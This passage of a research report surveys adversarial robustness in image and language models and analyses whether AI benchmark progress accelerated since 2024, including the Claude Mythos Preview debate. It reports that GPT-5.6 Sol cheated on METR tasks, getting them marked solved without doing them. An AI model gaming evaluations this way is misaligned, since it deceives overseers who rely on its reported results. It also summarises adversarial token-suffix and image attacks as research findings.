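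RobustBench's rules follow from this experience. It generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run a search while classifying, because these features often make attacks harder to carry out without making the network much more robust. The rules don't catch everything. A 2021 defence built on that year's record network scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, which would have beaten the record by almost five points. Examples made to fool the original network then reduced the defence's score to 64.2%, below the original network's own score.

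*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence that looked more convincing but wasn't very robust against attacks designed for it. Its score under AutoAttack was high but plausible, and attacks on it produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which researchers had previously seen in robust networks. But its gradients were misleading too. An earlier defence called ME-Net had failed in the same way.

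Other gains are small enough to disappear in a stricter test. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes a component that removes small variations inside a trained network. On a small network, it raised robust accuracy from 51.6% to as much as 55.3%, even against an attack adapted to it. But on RobustBench, two much larger networks score lower with this component (73.1% and 68.9%) than the same designs do without it (73.7% and 71.1%).

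A sudden rise in robust accuracy is weaker evidence of progress than a sudden rise in ordinary accuracy, because the difficulty of ordinary test images is fixed, whereas a robustness score can only be as reliable as the best attack anyone has tried.

### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether robust networks were simply too small. They trained image networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters against a ten-step PGD attack. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality from seven versions of image generators. They used 233 combinations of network and training set.

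They fitted three kinds of scaling law to the results. One has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for language models:

loss = E′ + A/N^α + B′/D^β

Here D is the number of pictures. E′ and B′ replace the fixed E and B because these values depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID. They fitted the formula on some of the generators, and it accurately predicted the loss for two they had left out.

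How much a network gains from more data depends on the quality of that data. With the worst pictures, the best use of ten times the compute was to make the network 5.4 times larger and the training set only 1.9 times larger. With good pictures, both should grow about threefold.

By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more pictures, and it scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. They then set the current record of 73.7% by training a larger network with more than 10^21 operations.

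But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic pictures and unlimited compute. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and on average got about 64% right. If people got all the other 7,371 test pictures right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%.

Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid. In many of these, most viewers saw the object the network had named instead of the labelled one, so a network that agreed with people would be marked wrong. Without the invalid pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people score an estimated 96.5%.

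The predicted limit is strikingly close to the human score, but that score comes from only three researchers, and the attack was aimed at a network rather than at them. The human score may also fall as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people are more easily fooled by pictures made to attack a robust network than by those made to attack an ordinary one.

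Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. That is about a billion times the compute used for their record network, an increase that would take 15 years if compute doubled every six months. The test involves only tiny pictures in ten classes. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, but scaling alone would be practical only if the estimate were many orders of magnitude too high. They conclude that real progress needs more efficient training and better network designs.

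### Attempts to do better since 2024

"Fast" adversarial training could reduce the compute needed by using a single-step attack, but networks trained this way sometimes suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks partway through training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its basic fast method failed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.4% on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack, compared with 50.5% for a small network of the same kind trained with the slower method. The safeguarded method therefore saves compute but doesn't make networks more robust than the slower method does.

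Larger models and more training data also make networks without adversarial training slightly harder to fool. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. A tenfold increase in data reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures resisted the attacks better than models trained on far larger but less selective collections.

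Another idea is to use more compute on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models were instructed to ignore the attacker's text. Attacks through text became less successful as the models reasoned for longer, with success rates approaching zero in several cases. Attacks through pictures did not, and still succeeded 39% of the time against OpenAI's o1 model at the highest level of compute shown, even though the attackers couldn't see inside the model. The paper's explanation is that a model can't follow an instruction about a picture it misreads. Newer models may do better, since o1 dates from 2024.

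### Language models as classifiers

Text offers a better test of whether scale helps, because language models come in a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They trained the models on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The attacks add a short string of tokens, usually nonsense, to the end of the text. The strongest attack, GCG, uses gradients to replace one token at a time with the one that most pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

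Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer. Results for the Qwen2.5 models were similarly mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

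Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to create 200 new examples and trained it on a mix of attacked and normal text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Accuracy on normal text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the early image networks. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to become equally resistant.

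The attacker can also spend more. The researchers measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender did more adversarial training:

attack compute ∝ (adversarial training compute)^s

If s is 1, the attacker has to double its spending whenever the defender does. For every model size in the study, s was below 1. If s were 0.7, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only about 25 times as much.

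However, the curves for larger models start higher, so an attacker needs more compute from the start. If this continues as models grow, attacks could eventually need more compute than the defence. Howe and colleagues present this as a long-run possibility, and none of the models they tested had reached that point. Their comparison is also somewhat unfair to the defender, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new search for every text.

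Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack changed. Models trained to resist strings at the end of a text were then tested on strings inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But when the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it well. KataGo had a similar problem with new versions of the ring attack.

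These results cover one kind of defence on fairly simple tasks. Companies that run chatbots probably also use separate filters on inputs and outputs, and Howe and colleagues didn't test such combinations.

### Ordinary changes in the pictures

Most pictures that a classifier is given in use differ from its training set because of the camera, the weather or the style, not because an attacker altered them. Resistance to adversarial examples is a poor predictor of accuracy on such pictures. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. A normally trained network got 74% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of artificial damage, but fog is a clear exception.

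Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied how ImageNet models do on new pictures that nobody has altered. The better a model did on the usual ImageNet test, the better it did on the new pictures, and on suitably stretched axes most models lay close to a straight line. A model can therefore improve on new pictures just by being a better classifier. To separate this from any special ability to cope with change, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

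effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy the line predicts

Effective robustness is how far a model's score on the new pictures exceeds the score predicted from its result on the usual test. If models that score 75% on the usual test typically score 60% on the new pictures, a model that scores 75% and 68% has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points. A model that improves to 80% and 66% has none if 66% is the predicted score. Few of the 204 models in the study clearly beat their predicted scores. Training models to resist artificial changes, including adversarial training, gave little or no benefit, while training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes helped.

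CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. It learned to match text with pictures from 400 million captioned pictures on the internet. It can classify a new picture by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. Its largest version scored 76% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network. But on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60% and ResNet-101 scored 25%. On photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, the scores were 72% and 33%.

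CLIP's results are one of the best-documented departures from a trend in AI. On several sets of pictures, CLIP beat models with the same ImageNet accuracy by far more than the normal scatter between models, so gradual improvement on ImageNet can't explain its lead. This resembles a level jump, but the trend line compares models rather than years, so it doesn't show how many years ahead CLIP was.

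CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, any of which might have made it more robust. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of pictures, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of text when classifying, and the training loss. They found that the variety of the pictures was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. For example, they recovered the original captions for part of ImageNet and trained a CLIP-style model on those pictures and captions, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model.

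This explanation makes the jump less mysterious, but the jump is still real. A sketch is a new kind of picture for a network that has seen only ImageNet's photographs, but probably not for one trained on pictures from across the internet. The advantage also depended on how people used the model. When CLIP's developers fitted a new classifier to ImageNet's labelled pictures, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 9 percentage points, but average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly. CLIP's success also can't be credited to brute-force scaling alone. Its developers needed a huge collection to get such varied pictures, but in Fang and colleagues' experiments, adding more pictures of the same kind did little for effective robustness.

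## Benchmark scores over time

To tell whether overall AI progress has sped up, researchers need a measure that covers several years of models. Few single benchmarks stay informative that long, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon do. Progress on both has been faster since 2024.

### How the two measures work

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using the item response theory described earlier. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The trend usually follows the frontier, meaning the highest score any model had reached by each date.

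METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To estimate it, they:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically.
2. Pay skilled people to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed.
3. Run the AI model on every task, currently six times each.
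4. Fit a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, using the logarithm of the human time.

The curve can be written as:

chance of success = σ(k × log₂(h / t))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is how long the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. If h is 60 minutes and k is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about 12 minutes.

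The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person takes, and an AI model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are probably slower than someone who does similar work every day.

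### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted a line with one bend to the 17 that had set a new ECI record. The best fit bends in April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. In the same kind of analysis, METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The size and date of the ECI bend are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. When the researchers resampled the data at random, a bent line fit better than a straight one about 80% of the time on the stricter of two criteria. A similar method used by Ho and colleagues detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none, so the bend alone would be weak evidence of a speed-up.

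The earlier, slower rate of eight points a year is less reliable than the later one. It averages two large jumps and a long period with almost no change. The record rose by almost 15 points in the three months between Gopher and GPT-3.5, though Gopher's score could be anywhere from 82 to 110. GPT-4 added another 7 points a year later. The record then hardly moved for nearly a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by less than a point. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, although leaving them out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

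The later rate is much steadier. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, models that set records since September 2024 lie close to a straight line rising 14 points a year. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress had kept accelerating after the break, the second figure should be clearly higher.

GPT-6 Astra provided a small test of that line, since the last record in the fitted data is from June 2026 and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. The line predicts a score of 165.3 for that date. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists 167, about six weeks ahead of the trend. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The trend predicts about 168 for a record-setting model released that week, with a 90% range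 of roughly 165 to 174. A score at the top of that range would be only about five months ahead of the trend. A model would have to beat the line by 140 points to meet AI Impacts' ten-year bar.

### METR's longest measurements

In METR's original data, the frontier time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR (2026) then revised its test suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new estimates are mostly within the old margins of error, but the recent trend is steeper.

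| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. With the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Changing the tasks therefore made progress since 2023 look about 26% faster, which is more than half the 40% speed-up Epoch AI found in the older data. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

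The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new suite gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval spans about nine months of progress.

The newest models are near the limit of what the test can measure. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but for Claude Mythos Preview it could only say at least 16 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks of that length or longer. It adds that METR had no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, getting tasks marked as solved without properly doing them. So METR's series can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the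 spring of 2026.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the smoothness of the trend comes largely from the method. Because METR fits a logistic curve and has few long tasks, a new model that solves one more long task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to push the frontier. This is a good reason not to infer much from how neatly the points line up, but it is a weaker objection to the speed-up, since METR used the same kind of curve for models from before and after 2024.

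### Eight curves and four measures

Curves other than a line with one bend can also describe faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

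| Curve | Formula for the score at time t | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Progress never changed pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one break | Break chosen automatically | The pace may have changed once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
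| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises, by an amount that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors on later ones. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on the six months after each cut-off.

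They also prepared each series in four ways, in case the choice of models affected the results. One version used only record-setting models, and another used every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either by holding the last record until the next one or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. To see which curves were nearly as good as the best, they left out one data point or a block of days at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. Their main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

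Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best across the three measures, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, though, several steadily accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

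One hard-to-avoid weakness of the test is that the researchers had seen the later data, even though the curves were fitted without it. Epoch AI tried a separate line for reasoning models because they had become important since June 2024, when nobody outside the laboratories would have thought to do so. The ECI's straight path after the report came out is better support for a single change of pace, because that data wasn't available when the researchers ran the test.

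Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress consist largely of programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to mark. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a new benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience. They still struggle with it, but the benchmark is too new to show whether that ability has been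 improving faster.

### How big the break was

When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's ECI trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. This suggests a level jump of roughly 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6.4 points a year. The jump is small by AI Impacts' standard, and its size is uncertain because the 90% ranges around the two lines overlap at that date. The change in rate matters more, because after a year on the steeper line a model is another 8 points ahead.

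The two separate lines also help to explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That analysis required the two parts of its line to meet, so the line couldn't jump in September and had to bend earlier to fit the higher scores that followed. The two separate lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, but that doesn't mean anything special happened then.

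Reasoning models may not account for all of the speed-up, however. The slow rate for non-reasoning models includes the year in which no model beat GPT-4. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, close to the 14 points a year for reasoning models. Counting from the end of a pause makes the later pace look faster, and these scores have wide margins of error. Still, something already seems to have been speeding up progress in non-reasoning models.

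### What could have caused it

Reinforcement learning is the most popular explanation for the speedup. It fits the timing and would explain why progress accelerated in mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML V2. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster growth in time horizons to reinforcement learning. It forecasts that progress will slow, as Redwood Research also warned, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute, probably in 2026 or 2027. The ECI's growth hadn't slowed by September 2026, but that is too early to count against the forecast.

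Longer answers, which take more compute, are another possible explanation. Five of the 13 ECI records since September 2024 belong to "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which spend extra compute on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points above the ordinary GPT-5.5, or about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. Comparing a Pro version with an ordinary predecessor therefore overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

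Researchers can partly test whether longer answers explain the progress by making a model answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a set of short tasks to do this and puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Before Astra came out, the same researchers' median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. So longer answers can't account for all of the recent progress. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Results from a 2026 model are also weak evidence about progress in 2024.

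Comparing two versions of one model is closer to an experiment. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and its reasoning version, R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, both from July 2025, score 139.0 without reasoning and 144.8 with it. The "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only about one point higher than the original. The DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are similar in size to the level jump of 4.7 points, so adding reasoning to an existing model could plausibly explain that jump. They don't explain why scores then kept rising faster. They also don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, because both changed together.

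Spending may also have contributed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute. But that growth came mostly after the ECI's bend, so it may be as much a result of better models as a cause. Researchers could test whether compute explains the bend by plotting capability against total compute instead of dates. If the models after 2024 lie on the same curve as earlier ones, capability rose faster because developers increased compute faster.

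Todd's figures also show how total growth can accelerate even when each part grows at a constant rate. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with sales of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The ECI frontier could speed up in a similar way if a faster-improving company overtook the leader, but that probably didn't happen, since OpenAI set ten of the 13 records.

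The break could also come partly from the newer benchmarks in the index, as Lewis suspects. Companies also train for the skills that popular benchmarks measure. The measures cover many of the same models and mostly the same two fields, so a bias could affect all of them, which makes their agreement less reassuring. A better check would run models from 2023 to 2026 on a set of tasks that no developer had seen, in fields that developers hadn't targeted. If the speed-up disappeared on those tasks, the choice of benchmarks would be its likely cause.

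### One model, two scores

A single benchmark can mislead much more than a combined index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model as it works.

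The previous best score that the foundation had reported was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, six weeks earlier. Changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's score, more than the 32-point gain from Opus 5 to Astra on the standard harness. The higher score is a fair measure of what Astra can do with suitable software around it, but only the standard score is comparable with earlier models' scores, and the foundation treats it that way. Comparing 99.9% with 30.2% makes the gain look about twice as large as it was on the standard harness.

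An index can have the same problem if its owner changes the tests. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, updated its index twice in one week that September.

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

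Neither model had changed, but anyone who plotted the leading score without checking the version would see a 13-point drop in a week. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem by re-estimating all ECI scores when it adds data, which is why o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another.

Companies' own comparisons need the same care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine are 7% of the test, so the lead depends partly on how hard they were.

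### Wrong answers and leaked questions

Some benchmarks contain serious mistakes. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from software projects and tests its repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no honest solution could pass those tests, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%.

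Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics questions. A corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the questions. This affects the April report, which had used FrontierMath in its mathematics index. Errors can create a false speed-up, though they don't always. If a test has wrong answers for one question in ten, a perfect model scores 90%, so progress seems to stall near the top. Correcting the answers raises the same model's score to 100%.

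Errors in the benchmark questions are still too small to explain the largest gains. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected questions. The exact gain is uncertain because the two sets of questions aren't identical.

METR also had to repair its suite, removing 15 tasks and updating 53 in its January revision, generally because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

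Contamination means that a model met the test questions during training. If a model can really solve a share p of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share c of all questions, chosen at random, then:

observed score = p + c × (1 − p)

A model that can solve half the questions on a benchmark, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the rest, scores 60%. Leakage raises every model's score, but it makes progress look much faster only if it grows over time, which it tends to do as questions and answers spread across the internet. If the memorised share rose from zero to a fifth over two years, scores would climb by 5 points a year with no improvement in ability.

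OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, an important benchmark, found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. To reduce the risk of memorisation, Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. METR has private tasks and requires the companies that run open models for it not to keep the data. Contamination is therefore less likely to explain the faster growth in METR's time horizons than to explain rising scores on a public test.

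### Why the trend can't name its cause

Progress in programming and mathematics has probably sped up, though exactly when and by how much is unclear. The ECI has risen at a faster pace for two years, and METR's time horizons also grew faster until the test ran short of long tasks.

A graph of benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. If progress rose from 8 to 15 points a year, reinforcement learning might account for 5 of the extra 7 points and spending for 2, or the other way round, and the graph would look the same. More years of data would make the estimate of 15 more precise but wouldn't separate the two contributions. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, longer answers and written reasoning all became more common within the same few months, so their timing doesn't separate their effects either.

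Separating them requires experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as training copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and giving them the same compute per answer. Few outsiders can afford to do that with frontier models, and developers have reasons to keep their own results secret. METR did get access to internal evidence for its November 2026 assessment of how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating. Globaia reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

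## Claude Mythos Preview as a disputed jump

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at breaking into software, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. It also includes a statistical test of whether the company's progress had sped up, which gave outsiders a specific result to debate.

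Anthropic runs the test because its safety rules set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. AI can't be causing such a speed-up if capability is rising no faster than before, but if capability is rising faster, Anthropic has to find out why.

### A private index that bends upward

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It uses the same statistical model, with data on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks. The model data comes mostly from Epoch AI, and the benchmarks are mostly internal. Few tests connect the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with the public index. Anthropic tracks only Claude models that set a company record, each in its best configuration. That leaves few points, but until Mythos Preview they lay close to a straight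 line.

To look for a speed-up, Anthropic calculated the slope ratio, which is the later pace divided by the earlier one. It split the record at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. Splitting at Opus 4.5 gives the lowest ratio, with the pace rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and splitting at Opus 4.6 gives the highest, with a rise from 15.7 to 67.4.

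The higher ratio depends on at most two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were released 61 days apart and differ by about 8 points on Anthropic's chart. That is a rate of about 48 points a year, but the same gain in 43 days would be a rate of about 68. The ratio can therefore change a lot if a company finishes testing a model a few weeks earlier or later.

Anthropic checked whether the bend was an artifact of the data. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it repeated the analysis for each past release with only the data available then, to see whether the newest model always looks like a break. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. The choice of benchmarks worried Anthropic most, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look better or worse. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for it, which makes its score less certain.

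Anthropic credits the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details would help competitors. Outside reviewers saw more than the public did, but nobody else can check the claim. Anthropic's point about timing is easier to accept, since Mythos Preview can't have sped up the work that produced it. Any help from AI would have come from earlier models.

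### Five months ahead, or more

The clearest estimate of the jump comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. There Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

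Other analysts get larger numbers from the same chart. Some count the whole 8-point gain since Opus 4.6, which is about seven months of progress at 13.6 points a year. But the trend line already accounts for 2.3 of those points, because two months had passed. Others multiply the two months by the highest slope ratio, 4.3, and get 8.6 months of progress. Subtracting the two months leaves 6.6, which still depends on the least reliable of the three slopes.

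Measuring the model's lead from its announcement is fairer than measuring it from 24 February, six weeks earlier, when Anthropic began using an early version internally. The earlier date would put the model about six and a half months ahead, but other models also spend time in internal testing before release, and the score is for the finished version.

The score has a wide margin of error. In a later edition of the index, Mythos Preview's 95% interval runs from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 points above. If the old trend line is exactly right, the model could be three to nine months ahead of it. Even nine months is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

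A one-off jump of this size is enough to produce high slope ratios, even if the underlying pace never changes:

ratio ≈ 1 + (points above the old line) / (points the old line rises after the split)

Two months after the split, the old line has risen 2.3 points, so a model 5.8 points above it gives a ratio of about 3.6. If the gap stays at 5.8 points, the ratio falls to 2.1 after four and a half months and to 1.4 after a year. A level jump can therefore be expected to produce a ratio above 2 soon after a release. The ratio is evidence of a rate change only if later models keep it high.

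### Claude against Claude, or against everyone

The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. *Claude Mythos #3*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reports that on this scale Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the field. Earlier Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and this one was narrowly ahead.

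Suppose OpenAI's best model scores 155, the best Claude scores 150, and Anthropic's old trend predicts 151 for the next Claude. If that model scores 156, it is 5 points above Anthropic's trend but raises the best score in the world by only 1 point.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful. Anthropic's own warning about its index is a reason for doubt, because few tests connect its scores with the public ones. A small error in the conversion could move every Claude model up or down together. That could change whether Mythos Preview led or trailed OpenAI's models, but not its distance from earlier Claude models.

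Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is probably meaningful but prefers to compare Claude models only with each other. Earlier Claude models had weaknesses that lowered their scores on the index, and he expects Mythos Preview to have the same ones. If it scores well despite them, something has changed, and people should expect more from the next Claude models than the old trend implied.

Anthropic built the index to judge whether its research had sped up, and a company's own record is the right comparison for that. It is less suitable for judging whether AI as a whole has jumped, because a company that is behind can gain quickly by working out what its rivals already know. On Epoch AI's public index, record-setting models from all companies stayed close to one straight line through the summer of 2026, which fits Naam's account better than it fits a jump across the whole field.

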